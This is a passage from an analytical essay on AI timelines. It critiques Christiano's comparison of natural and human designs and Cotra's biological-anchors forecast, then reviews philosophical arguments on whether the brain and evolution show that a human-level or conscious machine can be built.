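Christiano also underestimated the energy needed to make a leaf. He gave 10 square metres of rice leaves a mass of 40 grams, when his own figures imply 200 to 500. He then used the energy content of fresh spinach, which is mostly water, although researchers normally measure leaf mass per area after drying. At about 4 kilocalories per gram, 350 grams of dry leaf contains 1.6 kilowatt-hours, not 0.01. At his price, 10 square metres of solar panel cost $2,000, equivalent to 40,000 kilowatt-hours, so the correction reduces the gap between panel and leaf from a factor of about 4 million to 25,000. Estimating the panel's energy from its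 measured payback time of a year, instead of its price, reduces the factor to a little over 2,000.

Christiano had noticed that something was wrong. His figure implied that a leaf needed only about a minute to capture as much energy as it took to grow, hundreds of times faster than any plant doubles. The corrected figure gives a little under three hours of sunshine, which is much more plausible.

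Some of his conclusions still hold. Living things are far cheaper to make, since even a factor of 2,000 is large. Solar panels convert a larger share of sunlight than leaves do, and that comparison doesn't depend on area, weight or price. But forecasting requires knowing the size of the gap, and correcting one row changed it by a factor of more than 1,000.

### How Cotra used the comparison

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra expected the developer to train one very large neural network, and estimated how much computation that would take.

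Cotra started from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the human brain. The central estimate for the machine was ten times higher, at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, the time in which the machine processes as much as a person does in one second. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 summary on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the factor of ten came partly from Christiano's comparison of evolved and human designs. It also came from rough comparisons between existing AI systems and animals, including one between a program that plays the video game StarCraft and a honeybee.

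A factor of ten in running the machine becomes roughly a factor of 100 in training it. Cotra assumed that a network has about one parameter, or adjustable number, for every 30 FLOP it performs in a subjective second. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The training computation is then

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP per subjective second and P the number of parameters. H is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped. The remaining part, K × P^α, is how many such stretches of experience the network needs, with K and α estimated from earlier machine learning.

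Making F ten times larger also makes P ten times larger, which multiplies the total by 10 × 10^α, or 100 if α is 1. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives Cotra's central estimate for a medium horizon (about 17 minutes to 12 days) as 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. If machines needed no more computation than brains, the same method would give about 3 × 10³² FLOP. If they needed 1,000 times as much, it would give about 3 × 10³⁸.

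Cotra used Christiano's survey again to adjust an estimate based on the computation in a human lifetime's learning, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra argued that growing up is more like manufacturing an artefact than running one, and cited Christiano's gaps between human and natural designs as one to three orders of magnitude in use and three to five in manufacture. This was one of several reasons Cotra chose a median of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 1,000 times higher. Some increase was clearly needed, since Meta used more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 without causing change on the scale of an industrial revolution.

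The factor of ten is harder to justify from the survey. Christiano's figures are mostly about energy, mass or cost, while Cotra needed to know how much arithmetic a machine must do to match a brain's abilities. His computing row compares how much arithmetic a chip and a brain can do per watt, not how much they need for the same task. A chip could use energy very inefficiently and still run a program that needs less arithmetic than a brain, or the reverse. To justify the factor from these figures, we have to assume that human designs fall short by a similar amount whatever resource we measure.

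But Cotra allowed about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side of the factor, so the machine might need anywhere from 10¹³ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per subjective second. That range is wide enough to cover most of the disagreements about Christiano's table.

### The case against a constant gap

In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky started an online discussion about the AI forecasts Open Philanthropy had promoted, and criticised the foundation for relying on Cotra's report. One commenter defended the report as better than the alternatives available at the time, but doubted the claim that human designs trail natural ones by about the same amount in every field. The claim's only support was Christiano's short document, and the commenter couldn't see how to repeat his method without guessing which measures he would have chosen.

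The commenter said the claim would be more convincing if someone chose the measures in advance, made the estimates more precise, added more cases and checked whether the pattern held in 2000 or 1950. Someone would also have to explain how the pattern applies to AI, for example why a forecaster should compare the size of a network with that of a brain rather than the computation used to train each. (Cotra did both, but gave the comparison with a lifetime's learning a weight of only 5 percent.) The commenter didn't blame Open Philanthropy for skipping this work, because it would have taken a lot of time and few people could do it.

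The commenter also sketched a theory, the last item on the list. Evolution and human engineering both search an enormous space of designs. As long as both are far from the best possible design, their results might depend mainly on how much of the space each has covered. The gap between their results would then be about the same in every field, provided that both had been optimizing the quantity being measured.

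We can write this as

log N − log H(t) = g(t)

where N is nature's performance in some field, H(t) is the best human performance at time t, and g(t) is the gap. The theory says that g(t) is roughly the same for every field. Since N hardly changes over a few decades, human performance must also improve at roughly the same rate in every field, as the commenter pointed out. Christiano's notes on the history of each technology, together with the flight figures given earlier, allow a rough test.

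| Field | Change | Orders of magnitude per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Operations per joule, 2000 to the V100 | About 2 |
| Digital cameras | Pixels per dollar, 1991 to about 2018 | About 1.4 |
| Solar panels | Price, 1960s to about 2018 | About 0.4 |
| Flight | Mass × distance per joule, Wright Flyer to Boeing 747-400 | About 0.14 |

The rates differ by a factor of about 14. Two of these rows use prices, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others, but computing and flight are both measured by energy. If those two fields had the same gap in one year, their gaps would differ by a factor of almost 100 ten years later. Finding the same gap across fields could therefore only be a coincidence of when it was measured.

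The theory also fits poorly when different cases are compared at the same date. A 747 and an albatross perform about equally well in still air. Solar panels that also make fuel are at least ten times as efficient as crops. The best computer-designed enzymes match typical natural ones but fall short of the best natural ones by three orders of magnitude. It is uncertain whether chips or brains are ahead.

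A defender of the theory could exclude several of these cases for not meeting its conditions, but excluding cases after seeing the results can make almost any pattern look regular. A good solar panel converts 23 percent of sunlight, so no leaf could ever be more than about four times better, and a hundredfold gap is impossible. The fastest enzymes are close to the diffusion limit, and crops weren't selected to store as much of a year's sunlight as possible. Without such cases, nature leads in most of those that remain. The eye outperforms the camera, kidneys outperform the dialysis machine, and a monarch butterfly uses less than a hundredth of the energy of an insect-sized robot to carry each gram the same distance. The conditions would also have to hold for intelligence, and nobody knows whether they do, because nobody knows how far the brain is from the best possible design.

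### Yudkowsky's objection from 2021

Yudkowsky had made a broader objection four years earlier in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written as imaginary conversations. He argued that brains and machines use resources so differently that we can infer very little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that human-level AI would arrive when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Yudkowsky thought that predicting its arrival from the brain's computation was no better, and only seemed more reasonable because we know how brains and chips use energy but not how brains, or the machines that will match them, use computation.

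He gave a reason to expect some tasks to take a computer far fewer operations than a brain. Neurons are slow, so a brain has to do many things at once and has time for perhaps 100 steps in a row during a quick act of perception. A computer can do billions of steps in a row. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one by doing its operations in turn, but a parallel machine can't always imitate a fast serial one. How many fewer operations the computer needs depends on what programmers know, which changes every year.

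Moravec's first forecast supports Yudkowsky's doubts about such predictions. In 1988 Moravec estimated the brain's power at 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and human-level AI to follow, by about 2010. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, by Yudkowsky's account, but human-level AI did not follow by 2010.

The 20-watt example is less convincing because extra electricity doesn't make a program smarter unless it powers more computation. Extra computation has improved neural networks by fairly predictable amounts, so Cotra had good reason to build a forecast around it. But Cotra still had to rely on the brain and evolution to estimate how much computation would be enough.

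Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, defended the report in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but thought the method could still set rough limits on when transformative AI would arrive. Setting such limits doesn't require the gap in Christiano's comparison to be constant, only unlikely to exceed some very large number.

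### How the forecast fared

Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and nearly 80 percent by 2100, and by 2022 had moved the median to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the report, Alexander writes that most forecasters in the discussion now expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He credits Cotra with foreseeing that developers would improve AI by building far larger computers. He attributes the late date mainly to the report's estimate of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same result with less computation.

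Cotra had said that this was the least researched part of the model. The main evidence was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress on transformative AI, with a halving every two to three years, or an improvement of about 30 percent a year. Epoch AI later put the improvement for leading AI systems at 200 percent a year, which is a tripling. Over six years, efficiency would grow about 5-fold at Cotra's rate and about 730-fold at Epoch AI's.

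Alexander relies on John Crox's 2025 review of a related model, in which Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, with all the trends combined, but it grew 10.7-fold. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

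A simple formula shows why growth matters so much:

years needed = log₁₀(computation required / computation used now) / log₁₀(yearly growth)

Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP, and Alexander describes the remaining distance as about 12 orders of magnitude. Covering that distance takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Removing Cotra's factor of ten between brain and machine would cut the requirement by two orders of magnitude, which saves less than four years at the slower rate and less than two at the faster one. Removing it could have mattered more in Cotra's own model, where growth slows once spending on training reaches 1 percent of the largest country's GDP, and two orders of magnitude then take about eight years.

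The late date is therefore weak evidence against Christiano's comparison. A forecast with the right gap would still have been much too late if it underestimated algorithmic progress so badly. The revised date of 2030 doesn't support the comparison either, because Crox changed the growth rates but not the requirement. Even if transformative AI arrives in 2030, changing the gap from 1 to 100 would move the forecast by only about four years at the faster rate, which is too little to show which gap is right when so much else in the model is uncertain.

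A more direct test is how much computation capable models use when they run. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and uses about two FLOP per parameter for each token. A person reads about four words a second, or a little over five tokens, so the model needs about 4 × 10¹² FLOP per second to keep up with that pace. That is less than 1/2,000 of Cotra's central estimate and about 1/200 of the estimate for the brain. Cotra had thought it quite unlikely that a transformative model could run on as little as 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, partly because human designs would then be much more efficient than natural ones, contrary to the pattern in other technologies.

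Llama 3.1 is not transformative, and reading and writing are only part of what a brain does. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which multiplies the computation they use. But a model of this size would need to produce about 12,000 tokens for every second of human-paced work to use 10¹⁶ FLOP.

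## Does the existence of the brain show that a mind can be built?

A forecast of when people will build a machine with human intellectual abilities assumes that they can. The usual reason for thinking so is that the human brain already has those abilities. The brain is strong evidence that a human-built mind is physically possible, but much weaker evidence that people will manage to build one. It also doesn't show whether such a machine would be conscious.

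### The argument in premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. The brain produces general intelligence.
3. Whatever a physical system produces, engineers could in principle produce too.
4. So a human-built mind is possible in principle.

People who deny that the brain is purely physical usually hold a strong form of dualism, in which a non-physical mind changes what the brain does. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this one. He adds that engineers might be able to imitate or create even a non-physical process, though this isn't obvious.

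The brain doesn't produce intelligence on its own. A newborn's brain needs a body, years of experience and other people before it can do algebra. Engineers can give a machine sensors, a body and teachers, so these requirements add to their work without making it impossible.

Most of the disagreement is about what engineers could produce. On a weak reading of the third premise, they could in principle make a working brain by putting the same atoms in the same arrangement. This is hard to deny if the brain is physical, but it isn't very interesting, because people already make new brains by having children. On a strong reading, engineers could get the same abilities from a different material, such as silicon. The brain's existence doesn't show this by itself, because it proves only that 1.4 kilograms of living tissue can think after years of growth and upbringing. Newcomb similarly argued that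 a bird proves only that something as light as a bird can fly.

Arguments that a mind could be built in silicon because the brain exists usually rely on simulation. In what he calls the emulation argument, Chalmers says that the brain is a machine, in the sense that it consists of parts that interact according to laws. He says that people will eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves, and that a machine that behaved this way would have human-level intelligence. He thinks emulation will be possible because a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as we like.

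Some philosophers and scientists deny that a computer could ever do what the brain does. J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 from Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Lucas thought that, for any given machine, a person could see the truth of some statement that the machine couldn't prove. Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that the brain doesn't work by following rules for handling symbols.

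Chalmers thinks these objections fail, but he points out that a human-built mind doesn't have to be a computer. If Penrose is right, engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same quantum processes as the brain. A human-built mind would then still be possible but look much less feasible, since nobody knows how to build such a device.

### From possible to feasible

Calling something possible "in principle" means only that the laws of physics don't forbid it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too, but "possible in principle bakes no bread". The Sun shows that a ball of gas can hold itself together and fuse hydrogen for billions of years, but nobody expects engineers to make another. People also can't yet build a self-copying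 cell from non-living parts, though bacteria show that such cells are possible.

To call a human-built mind feasible, we need some reason to think that people can find a design and afford to build it. Chalmers's other argument, which starts from evolution, tries to supply one:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce human-level AI before long.
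3. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the machine. He reasons that evolution produced the brain without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to build a mind much faster.

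The answer depends on a rule that people can soon do deliberately what evolution did blindly. Engineers have confirmed the rule for flight, but not for the self-copying cell, which evolved more than three billion years ago. Chalmers allows several centuries, and biologists have understood how DNA works for less than one, so the cell isn't a counterexample yet. But it shows that foresight and a working example don't guarantee quick success.

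Chalmers lists several ways to resist the argument. Evolution might have needed supernatural help, an enormously complicated history that nobody could repeat, or a great deal of luck. He responds by changing both premises to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes it more plausible that people could do the same, but anyone who thinks evolution was extraordinarily lucky will now reject the premise that it produced intelligence this way. Luck is hard to rule out because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however unlikely that was.

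Engineers can't learn what to build from either of Chalmers's arguments. Carlsmith found with the worm *C. elegans* that even a complete map of the neurons may not be enough to simulate an animal's behaviour. Chalmers himself was cautious about dates because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

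### Is the brain too complex to reproduce?

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, a defence of a book they first published in 2022, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) accept that the mind is entirely physical but deny that any machine will match it. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence, however fast computers become.

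They call a person a complex system in a technical sense. A person constantly exchanges energy with the surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts, and has no fixed set of possible states. Such systems are also non-ergodic, which means that the average over one history, however long, can differ from the average over all possible histories.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this using a gamble described by Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over all players, the money grows by 5 percent a round:

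(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

But a typical player wins about half the rounds, so that player's money shrinks by about 5 percent a round:

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents.

The same problem affects machine learning. A program learns by adjusting itself to reduce its average error on past examples. Statistical theory guarantees that it will do well on new examples only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep changing, so no amount of past data can prepare a machine for it.

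But a brain, too, has only the past to learn from, including its owner's experience and the evolutionary history that shaped it. Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that the brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. So at least one physical system can handle such processes, and non-ergodicity alone can't prevent a machine from doing the same. A machine also doesn't need a guarantee of success to do well.

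Landgrebe and Smith have a better argument against simulation. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture, and that a simulation would still require the right equations and the system's starting state. For a brain, that state includes roughly 10²⁶ particles and the environment. Storing even one byte per particle in the brain, which is far too little for a quantum state, would fill the memory of about 500 trillion B200 chips.

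Nobody is going to copy a brain particle by particle, but engineers don't need the exact state of any one brain. Billions of brains can think despite differing in detail, and each keeps thinking as it replaces its molecules and loses some of its cells, so much of the detail must be unimportant. Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligence needs the whole system to work, and point out that drugs and psychiatric illness can disrupt thought by disturbing only part of that system. This shows that some details matter, but a simulation could include those and leave out others.

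Their remaining objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow a single history and couldn't predict an open environment. This sets a higher standard for machines than for people, who also live through a single history and often predict the world badly. A machine that did no better could still have all the general abilities of a human.

Engineers also don't always need a model of the thing they want to match. The Wright brothers flew without a theory of flapping flight, and evolution produced the brain without any theory. *Back to Evolutionary Intelligence* (2024), a response to Landgrebe and Smith's book, proposes hybrid systems that evolve. Landgrebe and Smith would count a trained neural network as an implicit model, and they don't think training will ever produce an adequate one. They may be right, but this is a prediction about what engineers will find, which the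 mathematics of ergodicity doesn't prove. Kokotajlo argues that evolution would have produced a complex brain even if a simpler machine would do. If so, the brain's complexity isn't much evidence for their prediction either.

Landgrebe and Smith's prediction is at least testable. They expect machines to fail tests that developers can't see in advance and that examiners keep renewing. They have good reason to distrust some older scores. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from a widely used programming test and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, as well as signs that models had seen some of the answers in training. Landgrebe and Smith accept that flawed tests don't show that machines lack an ability. GPT-6 Astra's results in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against their prediction.

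### Can a machine learn to be human-like in a realistic time?

Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist, and they allow that it may run quickly. But they claim their theorem shows that nobody can find this program, or even a very poor approximation to it, by learning from data in a realistic time.

They imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can collect examples of situations and of what people do in them, with no errors or bias in the data. Any learning method is allowed, including those that nobody has invented yet. The finished program must fit within a given amount of memory. With a probability that isn't negligible, the method has to produce a program A for which

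Pr[A's behaviour in situation s is human-like] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. |B| is the number of possible behaviours, and |Bₛ| is the number that a person might show in situation s, so |Bₛ| / |B| is the chance that a random guess succeeds. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better than that.

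van Rooij and colleagues conclude that even this is intractable, meaning that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of n. Suppose, for illustration, that a method needs 2ⁿ steps and runs on a computer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second. It would take about a second for situations of 60 bits and 40,000 years for situations of 100 bits. Like most results of this kind, the theorem relies on the unproved but widely accepted assumption that certain hard problems have no fast solution.

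The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and is promised that these examples arose in one of two ways. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program predicts them noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to work out which is true. A result that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022 implies that this task is intractable.

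Now suppose that someone has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. It seems that they could use it to solve the puzzle:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and give them to the learning method.
2. Run the method many times, and test each program it produces on new examples.
3. If the best program does better than guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

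This procedure would solve the puzzle quickly, but no fast solution exists, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that there is no fast method for learning human-like behaviour.

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof goes wrong when it replaces situations with strings. A method could learn human behaviour without being able to learn the labels of arbitrary strings, because human behaviour has a lot of structure. People playing chess, for example, make moves that follow the rules. But the proof requires a method that works for any data a computer can generate quickly, including labels from a cryptographic function designed to hide every pattern. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method can learn everything of that kind, but this doesn't settle whether a method can learn human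 behaviour.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to another task. If we replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, every step is as valid as before. It would follow that no computer can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but a neural network did so in 2012. The same reasoning would even show that a computer can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

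Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions don't strengthen the case either. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real task must be at least as hard as the ideal one. Guerzhoy replies that giving the engineer perfect data made the task easier, but letting the data follow any pattern at all may have made it much harder.

Someone could try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour contains patterns that no method can learn. For example, people can carry out some algorithms that encrypt messages. But Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out every algorithm in their heads. If they use pen and paper, a learner that sees their working has an easier task. If they use a secret key that is missing from the data, the learner will certainly fail, but for an uninteresting reason.

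A repaired proof would also need to define "human-like" precisely and account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional neural networks learn easily from photographs because they detect the same small features everywhere in an image. A method with the right bias for human behaviour might succeed where a blind search would fail.

Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as it stands, but he doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. Van Rooij and colleagues set out to attack the claim that human-level AI is inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees with them that nobody has shown that it is.

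Without the proof, we have to rely on how real programs perform. A program choosing at random from 100,000 tokens would match a person's next token about once in 100,000 tries, and language models do far better, even after long passages. Van Rooij and colleagues call such systems "decoys" and expect careful tests to show that they differ from people in a vast number of situations. That may well be true of current systems, but it doesn't mean that better ones can't be built.

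The brain's existence doesn't refute the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues already accept that a suitable program exists and can run quickly, and the brain didn't arise in the way they say is infeasible. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, and there were no examples of modern human behaviour to copy. Children are a closer case, because they learn to behave like the people around them from fairly little data. This shows that something that starts with a child's inherited brain can learn human behaviour, but not that engineers can find a starting point that works as well.

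### When is an imitation the real thing?

The Wright brothers' aeroplane really flew, whereas a flight simulator can reproduce every movement of the controls without taking the pilot anywhere. The philosopher John Searle thought that a computer running a model of the mind was more like the simulator. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) he pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

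Some simulations do produce the real thing, though. A computer that simulates an adding machine gives correct sums, and one that simulates a chess player can beat a real opponent. A storm needs water to make people wet, but a sum is right as long as the number is correct. Most intellectual abilities are more like sums than storms. A proof can be valid whatever produced it, and a good plan works equally well whether a person or a machine thought of it.

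Searle doesn't dispute this in his best-known thought experiment. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for answering questions written in Chinese, a language he didn't know. He could follow the rules to produce answers that seemed fluent to people outside, although he understood nothing. Critics replied that the understanding belonged to the whole system of person, rulebook and room. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. Both sides assume that the answers are good and disagree only about whether the system understands Chinese.

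Chalmers avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. If machines produce outputs that seem superintelligent, he writes, they will transform the world whether or not they are conscious or truly intelligent. A similar dispute arose in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, where one reader objected that the case that AGI had already arrived seemed to depend on behaviourism and the Turing test, which judges a machine by its conversation. The objection is serious for claims about what goes on inside a machine, but not for claims about what it can do.

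A machine's behaviour could still be misleading if it had no general ability behind it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation and looks up the right one. It would talk like a person, but few people would call it intelligent. But no one could build it. There are about 10⁴³⁰ ways to arrange 100 words from a vocabulary of 20,000. Even if only one in 10³⁰⁰ of these made sense, the table would need far more entries than the observable universe has atoms. A real machine that talks well on any subject must therefore use a method that needs far less storage, so its behaviour in a wide range of unfamiliar situations is good evidence of general ability.

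The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought the remaining question was mostly about words. In a 1984 talk he said that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and this has no effect on how either machine performs. His comparison works well for ability but badly for pain, because whether a machine suffers doesn't depend on which verb we choose.

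Engineers also have to know which features of the brain to reproduce. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks imagined researchers of the 1890s who want to build a flying machine. A time machine puts them in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747 for a few hours. They return certain that artificial flight is possible and start copying what they saw, including the reclining seats and double-paned windows. They make the seat frames from solid steel, reasoning that if such a heavy aircraft can fly, weight can't be a problem.

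The researchers in Brooks's story have proof that a flying machine can be built, but they learn almost nothing useful from it. Brooks was criticising AI researchers who worked on separate pieces of human intelligence without knowing how they fitted together. He wanted them to build complete but simple robots that could act in the real world. The researchers in the story would eventually notice their mistake, because a machine made of seats and windows wouldn't take off. People who build a mind can likewise find missing abilities by testing what it does. But if they left out something that only consciousness needs, no test of ability would reveal it.

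### Does consciousness depend on life?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes seriously the idea that only living things can be conscious, in which case engineers may be leaving out something that consciousness requires. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that people too readily expect consciousness to come with intelligence because the two go together in humans. He doubts that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness.

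Part of his case is that brains, unlike computers, have no clear line between program and hardware. An engineer can move a program from one computer to another, and it will do the same thing. But neurons change their own connections and chemistry each time they are active, and they also have to keep themselves alive. If we can't separate what a brain computes from what it is made of, it is less obvious that another material could do everything that matters.

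Seth also starts from the view that brains constantly predict what is happening and correct their predictions. Many of these predictions are about the state of the body, such as its temperature and blood chemistry, and they help keep it alive. He suggests that emotions and the basic feeling of being alive come from this regulation, which continues down to the metabolism of single cells. A language model has no body to regulate and doesn't have to do anything to keep existing. Seth considers consciousness unlikely in current AI and more plausible in machines that are more like brains or living things, though he doesn't claim to have proved that machines can't be conscious.

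Functionalists disagree, holding that a mental state depends on what causes it and what it causes, and that the material makes no difference as long as these relations stay the same. Chalmers, who holds a view of this kind, thinks a system that duplicated our internal computational structure as well as our outputs would also duplicate consciousness and understanding.

Chalmers had defended this view in 1995 with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes. If the finished silicon brain isn't conscious, consciousness must have disappeared along the way. It might have vanished all at once, which would mean that replacing a single neuron out of 86 billion ended it. Or it might have faded gradually, while the person went on sincerely describing bright colours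 and sharp pains. Chalmers found both possibilities hard to believe and concluded that the silicon brain would probably be conscious.

A defender of Seth's view can reply that the chips may be impossible. Neurons respond to hormones, exchange chemicals with their neighbours and repair themselves, and a replacement that did all this might have to be a living cell. The defender can also reply that it isn't absurd for people to be sincerely wrong about their own experience, since some patients who lose their sight through brain damage insist that they can still see. But these patients only partly support that second reply, because they walk into furniture, while the person in the thought experiment behaves normally.

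Functionalists can also ask which feature of life matters for consciousness. If it is self-regulation, a robot that manages its own temperature, power supply and repairs already has some of it. If it is metabolism, Seth needs to explain why a different process that did the same job wouldn't be enough. The fact that every being we know to be conscious is alive doesn't show that consciousness requires life, since two centuries ago everything known to fly on wings under its own power was alive too. The comparison is limited, though, because nobody can observe consciousness in a machine as directly as people could see an aeroplane leave the ground.

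Even if Chalmers is right, a machine with human abilities might not be conscious. His argument applies only to machines that copy the brain's internal organisation. A language model, or some later machine built quite differently, could match what people do without copying how their brains do it. And even if Seth is right, a machine that isn't alive could still prove theorems, run a company or design other machines.

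The brain's existence shows that physics allows general intelligence, and neither Landgrebe and Smith nor van Rooij and colleagues have shown that machines can't have it. Whether people can build a generally intelligent machine depends on what engineers find, so the progress of real machines is better evidence on that question than the brain is. As for consciousness, the brain shows only that living matter can have it. A machine that passed every test of ability would settle the question of ability, but Seth and Chalmers could still disagree about whether it felt anything.

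## Does evolution's success show that intelligence is easy to produce?

Chalmers argues that people should find it easier to produce intelligence than evolution did, because evolution is blind and people have foresight. The inference is weaker than it looks, because people could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however rarely that happens. Clever animals outside our ancestry are better evidence. They suggest that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a crow or an octopus without extraordinary luck, but they don't show how hard it is to get from that level of intelligence to a human's.

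### From a blind process to directed engineers

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of the argument. One is about how difficult the problem is. It replaces Chalmers's single premise, that people can soon do what evolution did, with three:

1. If evolution produced human intelligence, doing so is not extremely hard for evolution.
2. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
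3. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

Whether engineers can match what evolution did depends on how good engineers are, and we can't learn that from the history of life. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone with enough faith in programmers doesn't need the argument from evolution, since brilliant programmers could also solve problems too hard for blind search.

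The other version requires less insight but an enormous amount of computation. Engineers could run genetic algorithms, programs that copy candidate solutions with random changes and keep the best, until they had repeated as much selection as our ancestors went through.

Both versions need the premise that intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom test it by comparing two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and intelligent beings evolve on most planets with life. In the other, intelligence takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In both cases, all observers will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. It makes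 the odds of intelligence evolving hard to infer from our own history, just as the odds of winning a lottery would be hard to work out for someone who had met only winners.

### Two rules for reasoning from our own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias, and the two main rules give very different answers.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers in some group, such as all beings whose intelligence evolved. Suppose there are 1,000 planets with life, and we think it equally likely that intelligence evolves on all of them or on only one. Either way, every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so finding that it evolved on ours leaves the odds at 1 to 1.

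SSA still lets us learn from things that observers don't need. Shulman and Bostrom's example is echolocation, which bats use to find insects in the dark. Suppose we think it equally likely that all planets with observers have echolocating animals and that only 1 percent do. A random observer is 100 times as likely to find such animals in the first case, so finding them on Earth makes the first case 100 times as likely as the second.

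Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), our existence also favours hypotheses with more observers like us. In the example of 1,000 planets, there are 1,000 times as many such observers if intelligence always evolves, so the odds become 1,000 to 1 that it does. If the alternative is that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the shift is so large that hardly any contrary evidence could outweigh it. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, someone who follows SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't hard to evolve, even if other evidence makes it a trillion trillion times as likely to be hard as not.

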